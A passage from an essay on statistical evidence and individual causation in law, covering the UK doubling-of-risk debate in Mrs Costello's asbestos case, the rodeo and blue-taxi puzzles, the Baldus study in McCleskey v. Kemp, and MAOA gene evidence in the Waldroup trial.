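Greif had argued that the exception was unnecessary because there were only two possible sources of the asbestos, one employer and the general air, and a court could simply ask whether the employer had more than doubled the risk.

The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2009. Lady Justice Smith thought that Parliament had ruled it out for mesothelioma. For other diseases with several possible causes, however, she endorsed the test. A claimant could prove causation, she said, by showing that the wrongful exposure had "at least doubled" the risk from everything else. She relied partly on a case from 2007, in which a smoker with bladder cancer had also worked with dyes. Cigarette smoke and the dyes both contained the chemicals responsible, and he won because his work had more than doubled the risk from smoking. (She probably meant "more than doubled",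 as Laleng and Feeny (2022), in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*, point out.)

All seven justices of the UK Supreme Court agreed that Mrs Costello's daughter should win. They disagreed with Smith about the statute, which they thought left judges to decide how causation must be proved, but they held that the *Fairchild* exception covers a single employer as well as several. Because that holding decided the appeal, their comments on doubling in other cases do not bind later courts, and they disagreed on that point.

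Lord Phillips accepted that the test is logically sound, but he had practical objections. Researchers had gathered most of their data from people who worked with large amounts of asbestos, then extrapolated to people who breathed very little. Victims had to remember what they had been doing decades earlier. The biology was also unsettled, so nobody could assume that each exposure contributed to the disease in proportion to the amount of dust inhaled. He was willing to use the test for other diseases if the possible causes were true alternatives and the data were good, though he called a relative risk of just over two a "tenuous basis" for a finding.

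Lord Rodger's objection would apply even if the data were perfect. He considered a hypothetical version of the brick-kiln case in which 70 of 100 men develop dermatitis if they cannot shower after work, and 30 of 100 do if they can. A man who had no shower and fell ill is either one of the 30 who would have fallen ill anyway or one of the extra 40, and the statistics cannot show which. Lord Rodger concluded that they prove only that the lack of a shower *probably* caused the man's dermatitis, whereas a court has to find, on the balance of probability, that it *actually* did. He wanted some further evidence that was not statistical, but it could be slight. For example, if a drug is strongly associated with an illness, it might be enough that the claimant fell ill immediately after taking it.

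The extra "actually" seems to add nothing. If all we know about the man is that he is one of the 70, and showers never cause dermatitis, the probability that the lack of a shower actually caused his illness is 40 in 70, or 57%. Lord Dyson found a better version of the distinction in a 1986 article by Steve Gold, which separates "fact probability", a statistical chance above 50%, from "belief probability", the judge's own belief that something happened. A judge may accept that three-quarters of the taxis in a town are blue without believing that a blue one hit the claimant. But Lord Dyson thought a judge could properly form such a belief from strong enough statistics, and he saw no reason in principle why a claimant should always need other evidence.

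Lady Hale agreed with Lord Rodger on the test. She wrote that risk is about what may happen and causation is about what has already happened, which is close to the statisticians' distinction between the effects of causes and the causes of effects. She then asked how a judge could be expected to ignore statistics. Judges routinely test what witnesses say against "the overall probabilities", by which they mean their own hunches about how people behave. Since judges were mostly middle-aged, middle-class men, she doubted that their hunches were better than well-researched figures.

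Lord Mance was reluctant, for moral reasons, to let figures alone prove a case, and hoped that if they ever could, it would happen only very rarely. He wrote that the law deals with the rights and wrongs of an individual situation and should not treat people, or even companies, as statistics. Lord Kerr worried that statistical evidence could carry a "false air of authority". He thought the expert evidence about Mrs Costello was a series of assumptions and speculations, with too little to connect it to her own experience. Lord Brown did not join the debate.

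### English courts since 2011

Lord Rodger said that judges should not follow Smith's guidance. But according to barristers' notes from Guildhall Chambers, the High Court accepted the test in 2012 for workers with lung and skin cancer who had made Phurnacite, a smokeless fuel. In *Epidemiological Uncertainty, Causation, and Drug Product Liability*, the law professor Goldberg (2014) described the test as gaining acceptance in the United Kingdom.

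In a later case, James Heneghan had died of lung cancer after six employers in succession exposed him to asbestos. The Court of Appeal's *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors* (2016) explains that statistics could show how much each employer had added to his risk, but biology could not show whose asbestos had triggered the cancer. According to Law Journals' *Professor Carl Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors*, the trial judge would not accept that an employer had materially contributed to the cancer unless it had more than doubled the risk. None of the employers had, but he still held them liable under the *Fairchild* exception, and the appeal judges upheld his decision.

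Defendants still try to turn the test into a requirement. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence argued that a man with multiple sclerosis must lose "as a matter of law" unless his exposure had more than doubled his risk. Laleng and Feeny, who report the argument, think a fixed threshold is wrong in both directions. (The judgment in Mrs Costello's case lists a Charles Feeny among Greif's barristers.)

In their example, the claimant relies on the argument defendants usually make. A healthy woman of 30 develops a blood clot in her leg a week after a flight from Bangkok. Her insurance excludes clots caused by long flights. One review puts the relative risk of a clot after such a flight at 1.7, so if a court required a doubled risk to prove causation, the insurer would have to pay. But neither she nor her family has any of the other known risk factors. Like Kozinski's smoker who never drank, she may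 therefore have had such a low background risk that the flight more than doubled it.

### Gatecrashers at the rodeo

Philosophers' standard example of the question that divided Lord Rodger and Lord Dyson comes from L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Of the thousand people watching a rodeo, 499 paid and 501 climbed over the fence, but nobody recorded who paid. The organiser picks one spectator and sues him for the price of a ticket. The chance that this man climbed the fence is 50.1%, so on the balance of probabilities he should lose. The organiser could then sue all thousand in turn and win every time, although he knows that 499 of them paid.

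Most people find this intolerable, and would still do so if 900 people had climbed the fence. American courts have refused similar claims. In *Smith v Rapid Transit* (1945), which Lord Dyson cited, a Massachusetts court held that a bus company was not liable merely because the bus that injured the plaintiff was probably one of its own.

The philosopher Judith Thomson proposed an explanation in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). She argued that proof requires evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness says that a blue taxi hit the claimant, she presumably says so because the taxi was blue. The number of blue taxis in town has no such connection to the colour of the taxi that hit the claimant. A verdict based only on that number could be correct, but Thomson thought only by luck.

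David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher replaced the causal connection with a counterfactual one in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the fact been different. The witness's testimony is sensitive because the witness would probably not have said "blue" if the taxi had been yellow. The rodeo evidence is not sensitive, because if the man had bought a ticket, there would have been 500 payers instead of 499 and the case against him would have looked practically the same.

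Both accounts fit Lord Rodger's judgment well. If Mrs Costello's tumour had come entirely from asbestos in the general air, her employment records, the dust estimates and the published studies would have been the same, even if the factory had trebled her risk. The accounts also explain why he would accept a claim from someone who fell ill immediately after taking a drug, because the timing would probably have been different if the drug had not contributed.

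They do less well with a finding that none of the judges disputed, that asbestos had caused Mrs Costello's mesothelioma. The court based this on general medical knowledge of the disease, although Lord Phillips allowed that a few cases might have some other, unknown cause. If hers had been one of those exceptions, the evidence in court would have been the same, so the finding was not sensitive. The judges showed no unease about it, apparently because such exceptions are so rare. That supports Lord Dyson's view that statistics can be enough if they are strong enough.

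Thomson's requirement is also hard to meet for the "but for" question itself. Mrs Costello's life without the factory never happened, so it left no traces and nobody witnessed it. Judges have to answer such questions from what usually happens. Lord Phillips noted that judges rely on the life expectancy of similar people when they estimate how long a dead claimant would otherwise have lived.

### Truth, fairness and incentives

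The usual reply to Thomson and to Enoch and his co-authors is that all evidence is probabilistic. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that supposedly individual evidence also depends on generalisations. We believe an eyewitness because people who say they saw something usually did. Suppose a witness in one town is right 70% of the time when she says a taxi was blue, and in another town blue taxis cause 75% of taxi accidents. A court that relies on the witness will be wrong in 30 cases out of 100, while one that relies on the accident figures will be wrong in 25. If the second court refuses to rely on the figures, and every claim against the blue company fails, it will be wrong in 75.

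Thomson can answer that the witness's evidence connects the verdict to the fact. But requiring that connection does not make verdicts correct more often, so the connection has to matter for some other reason. Enoch and his co-authors largely concede this. They doubt that a court should accept more mistakes merely so that its verdicts count as knowledge, and they defend sensitivity by its effect on people's behaviour. If courts held spectators liable on attendance figures, a spectator would have to pay damages whether or not he had bought a ticket, so the threat of a lawsuit would give him no reason to buy one.

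That argument applies to the rodeo spectator, who can do little about the attendance figures, but not to an employer, which controls how much dust its workers breathe. If the employer cleans the air, the workers' relative risk falls, and so does its chance of losing under a doubling rule. The evidence would be the same whatever caused a particular tumour, but it changes with the employer's conduct, which is what incentives are meant to influence. The argument therefore does not support Lord Rodger's refusal to find causation on such evidence.

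The doubling rule does create bad incentives, but for a different reason: an employer that raised the risk from 24 in a million to 47 would never pay, while one that raised it to 49 would pay for every case. The House of Lords' 2006 rule matched payment to harm more closely. Under that rule, Greif would have paid about 15% of the damages in every case like Mrs Costello's, which would roughly equal the harm its dust caused if the excess cases are the right ones to count.

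Accuracy cannot explain the *Fairchild* exception either. On the same assumption, a court that allowed every claim like Mrs Costello's would be wrong about causation in about 85 cases out of 100, compared with 15 if it rejected them all. The judges knew that the exception would make employers pay for illnesses they had not caused, and Lord Kerr said this was necessary to hold "the balance of justice between the parties". Lord Mance's complaint about treating people as statistics is also about fairness, and a court could accept it while admitting that this will lead to more wrong decisions.

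Lord Phillips's doubts, by contrast, were about whether verdicts would be accurate. In the taxi example, he said that the number of taxis each company has matters much less than how carefully it chooses its drivers and how many accidents it has had. Those facts are also statistics, but they describe a narrower and more relevant group. Goldberg recommends the same approach for drug cases, where an expert can adjust the average risk for the claimant's own risk factors. This evidence would make verdicts more accurate even if it were neither causally connected to the particular accident or illness nor sensitive to its cause.

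A judge may also be suspicious of a claimant who offers only general figures when better evidence was easy to get. If a taxi company's logs would show where its cars were that night, a 75% probability is a poor reason for the claimant not to ask for them. Mrs Costello's daughter could not have obtained such evidence, because no test could distinguish the factory's fibres from the rest.

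## McCleskey v. Kemp: a racial pattern in Georgia and one death sentence

In 1978 a jury in Fulton County, Georgia, convicted Warren McCleskey of murdering a police officer during an armed robbery, and the court sentenced him to death. McCleskey was Black, and the officer, who had answered a silent alarm at a furniture store, was white. McCleskey's lawyers later argued in the federal courts that race had influenced the sentence, relying mainly on a study of murder cases across Georgia. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987).

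No test could trace Mrs Costello's tumour to its source, but the people who decide on a death sentence might be able to explain their decision. In McCleskey's case, the law barred anyone from questioning the jurors about their verdict, and the district attorney's office did not require its lawyers to record why they sought the death penalty. The courts also had to consider intent, which does not arise with asbestos fibres. The victim's race might have affected the sentence without anyone intending it to.

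### The Georgia study

The law professor David Baldus and his colleagues Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth collected data on 2,484 homicide cases from the 1970s. They found large differences in how often prosecutors asked for the death penalty and how often defendants received it.

| Defendant and victim | Prosecutor sought death | Defendant received a death sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
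| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 15% | 1% |

Of defendants in white-victim cases, 11% received a death sentence, compared with 1% in Black-victim cases. Among defendants with white victims, Black defendants received death sentences almost three times as often as white defendants. Across all cases, however, the rate was higher for white defendants (7%) than for Black defendants (4%), because most Black defendants were accused of killing Black people, and those cases rarely ended in a death sentence.

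These raw rates do not show that race caused anything. For example, killings of white people might have happened more often during robberies, which Georgia law treats as a reason for a harsher sentence. Baldus therefore recorded some 230 other facts about the cases and used regression to account for them. A regression predicts an outcome from facts about each case, using the weights that fit the data best. The weight on the victim's race estimates how much outcomes differ by the victim's race when every other listed fact is the same.

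In a version of the analysis that controlled for 39 non-racial factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high if the victim was white. They were 4.9 times as high if the defendant had a previous conviction for murder, armed robbery or another very serious crime, and 2.3 times as high if the defendant was the prime mover in the killing. The defendant's race mattered much less, with odds 1.1 times as high for Black defendants.

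### Why 4.3 times the odds is not 4.3 times as likely

Both the majority and the dissenters wrote that defendants with white victims were "4.3 times as likely" to receive a death sentence. That is a mistake, because the 4.3 figure compares odds, not probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The table below shows how multiplying the odds by 4.3 changes different starting probabilities.

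| Chance of a death sentence if the victim is Black | Chance if the victim is white | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 |
| 14% | 41% | 27 |
| 50% | 81% | 31 |
| 96% | 99% | 3 |

Multiplying the odds by 4.3 makes a death sentence about four times as likely only when it was very unlikely to begin with. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1998) used the gap between 96% and 99% to show how "four times the odds" can mislead, and credited Arnold Barnett, among others, with finding the same confusion in the McCleskey decision. Justice William Brennan's dissent also gives the adjusted percentages, with death sentences in 11% of white-victim cases and about 5% of equally serious Black-victim cases. A death sentence was therefore 2.2 times as likely when the victim was white, not 4.3 times.

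The difference was largest in moderately severe cases. Baldus sorted cases into eight levels according to how aggravated the crime was. None of the 88 defendants at the lowest two levels received a death sentence, and 88% of the 58 at the highest level did. In the 326 cases between these levels, where juries had a real choice, the death-sentencing rate was 34.4% if the victim was white and 14.4% if the victim was Black. Baldus testified that McCleskey's case belonged in this group.

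Part of the explanation is arithmetic, since a fixed multiplier on the odds changes the probability least near 0% and 100%. But Baldus also believed that race stopped mattering in the worst cases because everyone agreed about them. Brennan linked this to *The American Jury* (1966), in which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel argued that jurors follow their sentiments most when the evidence is close.

### Did race affect some sentences?

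The trial judge who first heard the statistical evidence thought it was worthless. He raised reasonable worries about confounding. He said that the records left out plea offers and problems with witnesses' credibility, and that the effect of race became less statistically significant when the researchers added 20 more variables.

He also objected that the largest model had an r² of less than 0.5. This number measures how much of the variation in outcomes a model accounts for, but the judge wrongly took it to mean that the model failed to predict half of the cases. A low r² is not evidence against an effect. If the trial of Ann's drug had two equal groups, with illness rates of 30% and 12%, its r² would be only about 0.05, even though the drug caused 18 extra illnesses per 100 people.

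The state's expert argued that the racial gap arose because killings of white victims were worse. He showed that they had more aggravating features on average, but he did not check whether juries treated equally aggravated cases alike. McCleskey's experts did check, and they still found a racial gap.

An unrecorded feature of the cases might still explain part of the gap. In the middle group, a death sentence was 2.4 times as likely if the victim was white. To explain all of that difference, a single unrecorded feature would have to be at least 2.4 times as common in white-victim cases as in comparable Black-victim cases, and would have to make a death sentence at least 2.4 times as likely. It is hard to think of such a feature that the 230 recorded variables would not have covered. The claim that the victim's race affected some Georgia sentences is therefore well supported.

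The majority avoided saying so. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote its opinion, assumed that the study was statistically valid, but added in a footnote that this did not mean race had entered into any sentence. He thought even a sophisticated regression could show only a risk that it had. If "valid" means that there was no confounding and the gap did not arise by chance, Powell was wrong, because a gap of 20 percentage points could not exist unless the victim's race changed some outcomes. If it means only that the researchers calculated correctly, he left room for another explanation but did not identify one. He wrote that the Court would "decline to assume that what is unexplained is invidious".

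### Did race probably affect McCleskey's sentence?

The appeals court had stated the objection about individuals more directly, writing that the study "does not purport to show" that McCleskey was sentenced to death because of his race or his victim's (Los Angeles Times, 1986). McCleskey's own expert had testified that the models describe an average effect and that nobody can determine from statistics what happened in a given case. Powell quoted this testimony, along with Baldus's admission that nobody could say "to a moral certainty" what had influenced the decision.

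But a claim can be probable without being morally certain. Brennan calculated that 20 of every 34 defendants in McCleskey's position would not have received a death sentence if their victims had been Black. By the reasoning used in the Bendectin cases, the probability that the victim's race determined McCleskey's sentence was at least 59%, if there was no confounding and he was typical of the group. Equally strong figures would have met the Ninth Circuit's test in a suit against a drug company.

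This conclusion is much less secure than the claim that race affected some sentences. Suppose that a confident eyewitness doubles the chance of a death sentence, and that 60% of white-victim cases in the middle group have such a witness, compared with 30% of Black-victim cases. Allowing for that would reduce the relative risk from 2.4 to about 1.9, and the lower limit on the probability that race affected McCleskey's sentence would fall to just under 50%. Race would still have affected many sentences, but the figures would no longer show that it had probably affected his.

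The choice of reference class matters too. McCleskey had killed a police officer, which may have made a death sentence more likely whatever the victim's race. Justice Harry Blackmun, another dissenter, noted that of the 17 people charged with killing police officers in Fulton County between 1973 and 1979, only McCleskey received a death sentence. Prosecutors took only one of the others to a sentencing hearing. He had killed a Black officer and received a life sentence.

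Blackmun called this individualized evidence, but it still compares people, and the group is very small. He gave the victim's race in only two of the 17 cases. If most of the other officers were white, killers of white officers also escaped a death sentence, and the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of race. It does show that killing a police officer in Fulton County did not make a death sentence inevitable. Justice John Paul Stevens, who also dissented, wanted the lower courts to decide whether the facts of McCleskey's crime and his background put him in the group where race was most likely to matter.

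### Did anyone act from a racial motive?

One of McCleskey's two constitutional claims was that Georgia had denied him equal protection under the Fourteenth Amendment. To win it, he had to prove that someone who made a decision in his case acted with a discriminatory purpose. Even if its figures are exactly right, the Baldus study does little to prove this, because different patterns of jury behaviour could produce the same averages. Every jury might have been slightly more willing to choose death when the victim was white, or a few juries might have been much more willing and the rest unaffected.

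Prosecutors had asked for death in 70% of cases with a Black defendant and a white victim, so much of the difference arose before any jury considered a sentence. Prosecutors could produce a racial gap without thinking about race. Blackmun quoted researchers who suggested that prosecutors save expensive death-penalty trials for killings that disturb most of the community, and that these tend to be killings of white people. The lawyer who prosecuted McCleskey testified that race had not influenced him, and the study cannot show whether he was right.

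Powell therefore had good reason to say that the statistics did not show a discriminatory purpose in the people who decided McCleskey's case. He added that because criminal justice depends on discretion, the Court would require "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused that discretion. A 59% chance that race had made a difference would not have met that standard, even if intent had not been an issue.

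### Brennan's reply: the risk is the wrong

McCleskey also claimed that his sentence was cruel and unusual punishment under the Eighth Amendment. Brennan argued that this claim did not require proof that race had affected McCleskey's own sentence. The Supreme Court had struck down Georgia's earlier death-penalty law in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) because it produced arbitrary sentences, and in later cases the Court had asked whether a system created a substantial risk of arbitrariness. In 1980, the Court overturned a death sentence because one of Georgia's criteria was too vague, without asking whether the vagueness had affected that defendant.

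If Brennan is right, a court needs to know only that race affects some sentences and that the risk is large, so the difficulty of applying an average to McCleskey does not matter. He thought a better than even chance of racial influence was plainly too high, since courts will not convict someone whose guilt is merely more likely than not.

Powell replied that some risk of prejudice is inevitable, and that the Constitution requires safeguards rather than perfect results. He worried that McCleskey's argument would extend to prison sentences, other minorities, and even defendants' looks, since some studies suggested that attractive people received lighter punishments. Brennan called this worry "a fear of too much justice". He added that the Constitution specifically forbids racial discrimination, and that few future litigants would have a study as thorough as Baldus's.

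Brennan's rule would have spared some people whose sentences had nothing to do with the victim's race. By his figures, this was true of about 14 of every 34 defendants sentenced to death in the middle group. But nobody could tell which 14, and Brennan thought the state lost far less by imprisoning someone for life than a defendant lost by being executed. Stevens suggested keeping the death penalty only for the extreme crimes where race seemed to make no difference. Powell objected that this new limit would have borderline cases too.

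*David Baldus and the Legacy of McCleskey v. Kemp* recounts that Blackmun had rejected a similar challenge as an appeals judge in 1968. That challenge relied on the researcher Marvin Wolfgang's finding that Black men convicted of raping white women were 18 times as likely to receive a death sentence as other convicted rapists. Blackmun objected that the data did not cover the defendant's county and accounted for too few other factors. The Baldus study met both objections, and he said that his experience with the earlier case helped convince him.

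Georgia executed McCleskey in 1991. Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau later followed the defendants in the Baldus study to the end of their cases. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*, they found that people convicted of killing white victims were 17 times as likely to be executed as people convicted of killing Black victims.

### Employers have to explain themselves

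The Supreme Court had already accepted statistics as proof of discrimination in employment. In *Bazemore v. Friday*, decided a year before McCleskey's case, it held that a regression could help prove that an employer discriminated in pay, even if the analysis left out some factors that might matter.

Statistics can also help individual employees. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government accused a trucking company of keeping Black and Hispanic workers out of its best driving jobs, and presented statistics and more than 40 specific incidents as evidence. The Supreme Court held that once the government had proved a general practice of discrimination, courts could presume that each minority applicant had lost a job because of it. The company then had to show that it had turned down a particular applicant for a lawful reason.

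This presumption determines who loses if nobody can produce better evidence, but it does not make the statistics more informative about one applicant. The company is usually best able to find better evidence because it made the decision and keeps the personnel files.

One of Powell's reasons for treating death sentences differently was that an employer's decisions over the years can reveal a policy, whereas the Baldus study combined the decisions of hundreds of separate juries. This is a good reason to be cautious about attributing a motive to any one jury, but a weaker reason for ignoring the prosecutors, because a single district attorney had run the Fulton County office for 18 years. He testified that he had no guidelines on when to seek the death penalty and left the choice to his assistants.

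Powell also argued that the state had no practical opportunity to explain the disparity, because jurors cannot testify about their verdicts and prosecutors should not have to defend old decisions. Blackmun accepted the point about jurors but thought that prosecutors should have to explain their decisions. He would have applied the approach used in employment cases. Because McCleskey had shown a large disparity and a system open to abuse, the state would have had to give a racially neutral explanation. Under Powell's rule, the prosecutors' failure to keep records helped the state.

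### Racial justice acts

Powell suggested that McCleskey take his arguments to legislatures, and some states later changed the rules. North Carolina's Racial Justice Act of 2009 let prisoners challenge their death sentences with statistics about their county, their prosecutorial district or the whole state. The legislature repealed the act in 2013, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2020 that the repeal did not apply to prisoners who had already brought claims.

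One of them was Hasson Bacote, a Black man whom a Johnston County jury had sentenced to death in 2009. In February 2025, Judge Wayland Sermons ruled in his favour. The ACLU, which helped to bring the claim, reports in *North Carolina Judge Finds Racial Bias in Death Penalty in Landmark Case* (2025) that the judge found the act did not require Bacote to prove discrimination in his own case, but that he had proved it anyway. North Carolina had therefore adopted something close to Brennan's view that a racial pattern can be enough to overturn an individual sentence.

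Bacote's evidence about his own trial was also more specific than McCleskey's. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *North Carolina Court Finds Racial Bias in Death Penalty* (2025), prosecutors removed Black people from his jury at more than three times the rate of white people. The judge also cited the prosecutor's descriptions of Black defendants as a "thug", a "piece of trash" and "predators of the African plain". One trial has few jury strikes, so chance can distort the rates, but the prosecutors whose motives were in question made those strikes, and the language suggests what their motives were. Neither the strikes nor the language shows that a different jury would have spared Bacote, but the act did not require him to show that.

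The ruling did not change his sentence, because the governor had already commuted it to life without parole in December 2024. The state asked North Carolina's supreme court to review the ruling, arguing that the commutation had left nothing to decide (Poggio, 2025, *NC Fights Bias Finding In Death Row Case After Clemency*).

California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 applies to criminal cases generally and does not require a defendant to prove intentional discrimination. In *Bonds v. Superior Court* (2024), a California appeals court sent a case about a traffic stop back to the trial judge because he had looked for deliberate bias and not properly considered unconscious bias. The act also allows claims based on the victim's race, like McCleskey's.

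But California does not let a defendant challenge his charges with a county's statistics alone. In *Mosby v. Superior Court* (2024), a Black man facing the death penalty in Riverside County argued that prosecutors there sought it more often against Black defendants. The appeals court held that he also needed examples of similar defendants of other races who had done similar things but faced lesser charges. He had supplied them, so the court ordered a hearing.

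## Genes and brain scans as explanations of one defendant's violence

Warren McCleskey used a group pattern to challenge the people who had sentenced him, while other defendants have used such patterns to explain their own violence. The best-known example is the trial of Bradley Waldroup in Tennessee. On an autumn night in 2006, his estranged wife, Penny, and her friend Leslie Bradshaw drove to his trailer to drop off the couple's four children. Popular Science's *Can Your Genes Make You Kill?* reports that Waldroup started an argument, shot Bradshaw eight times, and then chased Penny, who survived, with a knife and a machete.

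Prosecutors charged Waldroup with first-degree murder, for which he could have been sentenced to death. A forensic psychiatrist told the jury that Waldroup had suffered severe abuse as a child and carried a low-activity variant of the MAOA gene. This gene codes for monoamine oxidase A, an enzyme that breaks down serotonin and other chemical messengers in the brain. According to New Statesman's *Why we can't blame warrior genes for violent crime* (2016), the defence experts claimed that he had been unable to reflect in the way that premeditated murder requires.

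In March 2009, after eleven hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Waldroup of voluntary manslaughter instead of murder, along with attempted second-degree murder and two counts of kidnapping. The judge sentenced him to 32 years. None of his grounds of appeal concerned the genetic evidence, according to the summary of the Tennessee Court of Criminal Appeals' decision in *State of Tennessee v. Davis Bradley Waldroup, Jr*, so the appeal judges did not have to assess it.

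Nobody can say how much the genetic evidence affected the verdict. *The Forensic Use of Behavioral Genetics in Criminal Proceedings* (McSwiggan, Elger and Appelbaum, 2017) reviewed eleven criminal cases in which lawyers raised the variant. Only in Waldroup's did a court let the jury hear about it before deciding on guilt. But to convict him of manslaughter, the jurors must have concluded that he killed in a passion after provocation, and they could have done so without the genetic evidence.

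### The Dunedin study

The testimony went back to a 2002 study by Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues, who wanted to know why some maltreated boys become violent when most do not. Their subjects came from a group of 1,037 children in Dunedin, New Zealand, whom researchers had assessed regularly from age three. At 26, 96% were still taking part. Between ages three and eleven, 8% of the children had suffered severe maltreatment and another 28% had probably suffered some.

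The main analysis covered only the males. The MAOA gene is on the X chromosome, so males have one copy and are easy to classify. In this sample, 37% had the low-activity variant. The researchers combined four measures of antisocial behaviour: conduct disorder in adolescence, convictions for violent crimes, a personality test, and reports from people who knew the men well.

On average, men with the low-activity variant were no more antisocial than the others. Maltreatment was associated with more antisocial behaviour, and the association was nearly three times as strong among men with the low-activity variant as among the others. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the size of one factor's effect depends on the other factor. Maltreatment multiplied the odds of a violent conviction by 9.8 among men with the low-activity variant (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 31). Among men with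 the high-activity variant, it multiplied the odds by 1.6, an increase that could easily have been due to chance.

In the study, men with both factors were 12% of the male cohort but accounted for 44% of its violent convictions, nearly six times as many convictions per man as in the rest of the cohort. But the 44% counts convictions, not convicted men, and the group had only about 60 members, so a few repeat offenders could have raised it a lot. Caspi and colleagues also put the share of risk attributable to the combination at 11%. For a group that makes up 12% of the cohort, that implies a relative risk of about two rather than nearly six, so the two figures cannot be measuring the same thing.

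They also reported that 85% of the severely maltreated men with the variant developed some form of antisocial behaviour. There were fewer than 20 such men, and "some form" included adolescent conduct disorder as well as violent crime.

### Fifteen years of replications

Caspi and colleagues called speculation about clinical uses premature until others had replicated the finding, which many have since done. Frazzetto, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2007), in *Early Trauma and Increased Risk for Physical Aggression during Adulthood*, studied 235 psychiatric outpatients and healthy volunteers and found the same pattern, in which men with both the variant and early trauma had higher aggression scores. McSwiggan and her co-authors list ten other studies with similar results, but also three large longitudinal studies that did not find the interaction.

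Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found the interaction moderately reliable. However, Byrd and Manuck, who carried out the second in 2014, thought the studies differed too much for an average effect size to mean anything. An interaction can exist and still be small, and a court would need to know its size to say anything about one defendant.

The studies conflict on who is at risk. In women, several found more antisocial behaviour with the *high*-activity variant. The review *Gene–environment interaction of monoamine oxidase A in relation to antisocial behaviour* includes a study of 546 Chinese schoolboys in which the high-activity variant was also the risky one, but only in combination with a second gene and sexual abuse. When researchers can choose among several outcomes, kinds of adversity and subgroups, some combination will often look significant by chance. Genome-wide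 studies, which test huge numbers of variants at once, have since confirmed few of the single-gene effects that psychiatric researchers reported in those years.

McSwiggan and colleagues conclude that the effect may be specific to white men who were severely maltreated as children. Waldroup would belong to that group if the testimony about his childhood was accurate.

### From the interaction to one killing

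If the interaction is real and Waldroup resembles the men in the Dunedin study, the arithmetic from the Bendectin cases is more favourable to his defence than one might expect. If 4% of men who were not maltreated have a violent conviction by age 26, whichever variant they carry, the study's odds ratios give the following rates.

| Group of men | Violent conviction by 26 |
|---|---|
| Not maltreated, either variant | 4% |
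| Maltreated, high-activity variant | 6.4% |
| Maltreated, low-activity variant | 29% |

Among maltreated men, the low-activity variant multiplies the risk of conviction by about four and a half. If nothing confounds the comparison, there is at least a 78% probability that a convicted man with both factors would not have been convicted without the variant. Confounding is less of a concern than usual because people don't choose their genes, and the Dunedin boys with the variant were no more likely than the others to have been maltreated.

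A factor can be a good explanation of why some people became violent even if it poorly predicts who will. People often object to genetic explanations because most people with the gene never hurt anyone. In the table, 71% of the men with both factors have no violent conviction, but that is not evidence against the variant being a cause in the other 29%. Similarly, benfluorex damaged some users' heart valves, although most users' valves stayed healthy.

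The calculation has other weaknesses, the first being that the size of the effect is uncertain. At the bottom of the study's confidence interval, the 29% becomes 11%, and the lower limit on the probability of causation drops from 78% to 44%. Maltreatment raised convictions more with one variant than with the other, but that difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.05), and first reports of an effect tend to exaggerate its size.

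Even a precise figure would only concern whether a man has any violent conviction by a certain age, and he can acquire one in many ways over many years. The jury had to judge one killing by Waldroup on one night. The variant might explain why a man gets into fights more often than others do without explaining a particular attack, which he might have made without it. Waldroup had carried the variant all his life, so it cannot by itself account for what he did that night, which also depended on the argument and on the rifle in his hand.

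The abuse is harder to interpret than the gene, because nobody assigned it at random. In *A Gene-Environment Interaction in Antisocial Behavior?*, a reply to the Dunedin study, Rowe and Harris suggested that the disruption of the children's lives, rather than the abuse itself, might make boys with the variant antisocial. If they are right, an abused boy whose life was otherwise stable belongs in a different reference class from one who moved between homes.

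Even if the variant did cause the killing, that would not show whether Waldroup premeditated it. A gene might contribute to violence by making a man suddenly lose control, or by making him more likely to hold a grudge and plan revenge. The Dunedin researchers counted violent convictions without separating planned attacks from impulsive ones.

### Framework evidence and diagnostic evidence

In *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014) propose that courts distinguish "framework" evidence, which describes a pattern in a group, from "diagnostic" evidence, which concerns whether the person in court is an instance of that pattern. In one of their examples, a woman of 38 with breast cancer sues her doctor for not recommending a mammogram. Expert testimony that research favours a first mammogram between 40 and 50 is framework evidence,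 while testimony that this woman, with her history, should have had one at 35 is diagnostic evidence.

They argue that judges should decide separately whether to admit each kind of testimony. Diagnostic testimony needs a sound framework, because nobody can be an instance of a pattern that does not exist. But even with a sound framework, experts may be unable to tell which individuals are instances of the pattern.

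Courts often ignore this difference. According to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *G2i Knowledge Brief* (2017), they require an expert to say that benzene caused a particular plaintiff's leukaemia, and they let firearms examiners testify that a cartridge case came from a particular gun. The Network points out that scientists can't reliably make either judgment. It also notes that courts are usually stricter with psychologists, who may explain what makes eyewitnesses unreliable but not say whether a particular witness was mistaken.

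In Waldroup's trial, the finding about maltreated men with the variant was framework evidence. It gave little support to the diagnostic claim that he could not have premeditated the killing. Tennessee's rule requires far more than the finding could show. The TBA Law Blog, published by the state's bar association, describes two appeal decisions under which an expert may testify about intent only if he can say that the defendant completely lacked the capacity to form it. The Dunedin study measured tendencies over many years and did not test anyone's capacity to plan.

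A New Mexico court heard the case of a man named Yepez, who had strangled his girlfriend's step-grandfather. An expert was ready to testify that the gene variant had made Yepez exceptionally prone to violence. The judge excluded the testimony, partly because the behaviour of people with the variant does not necessarily come from uncontrollable impulses.

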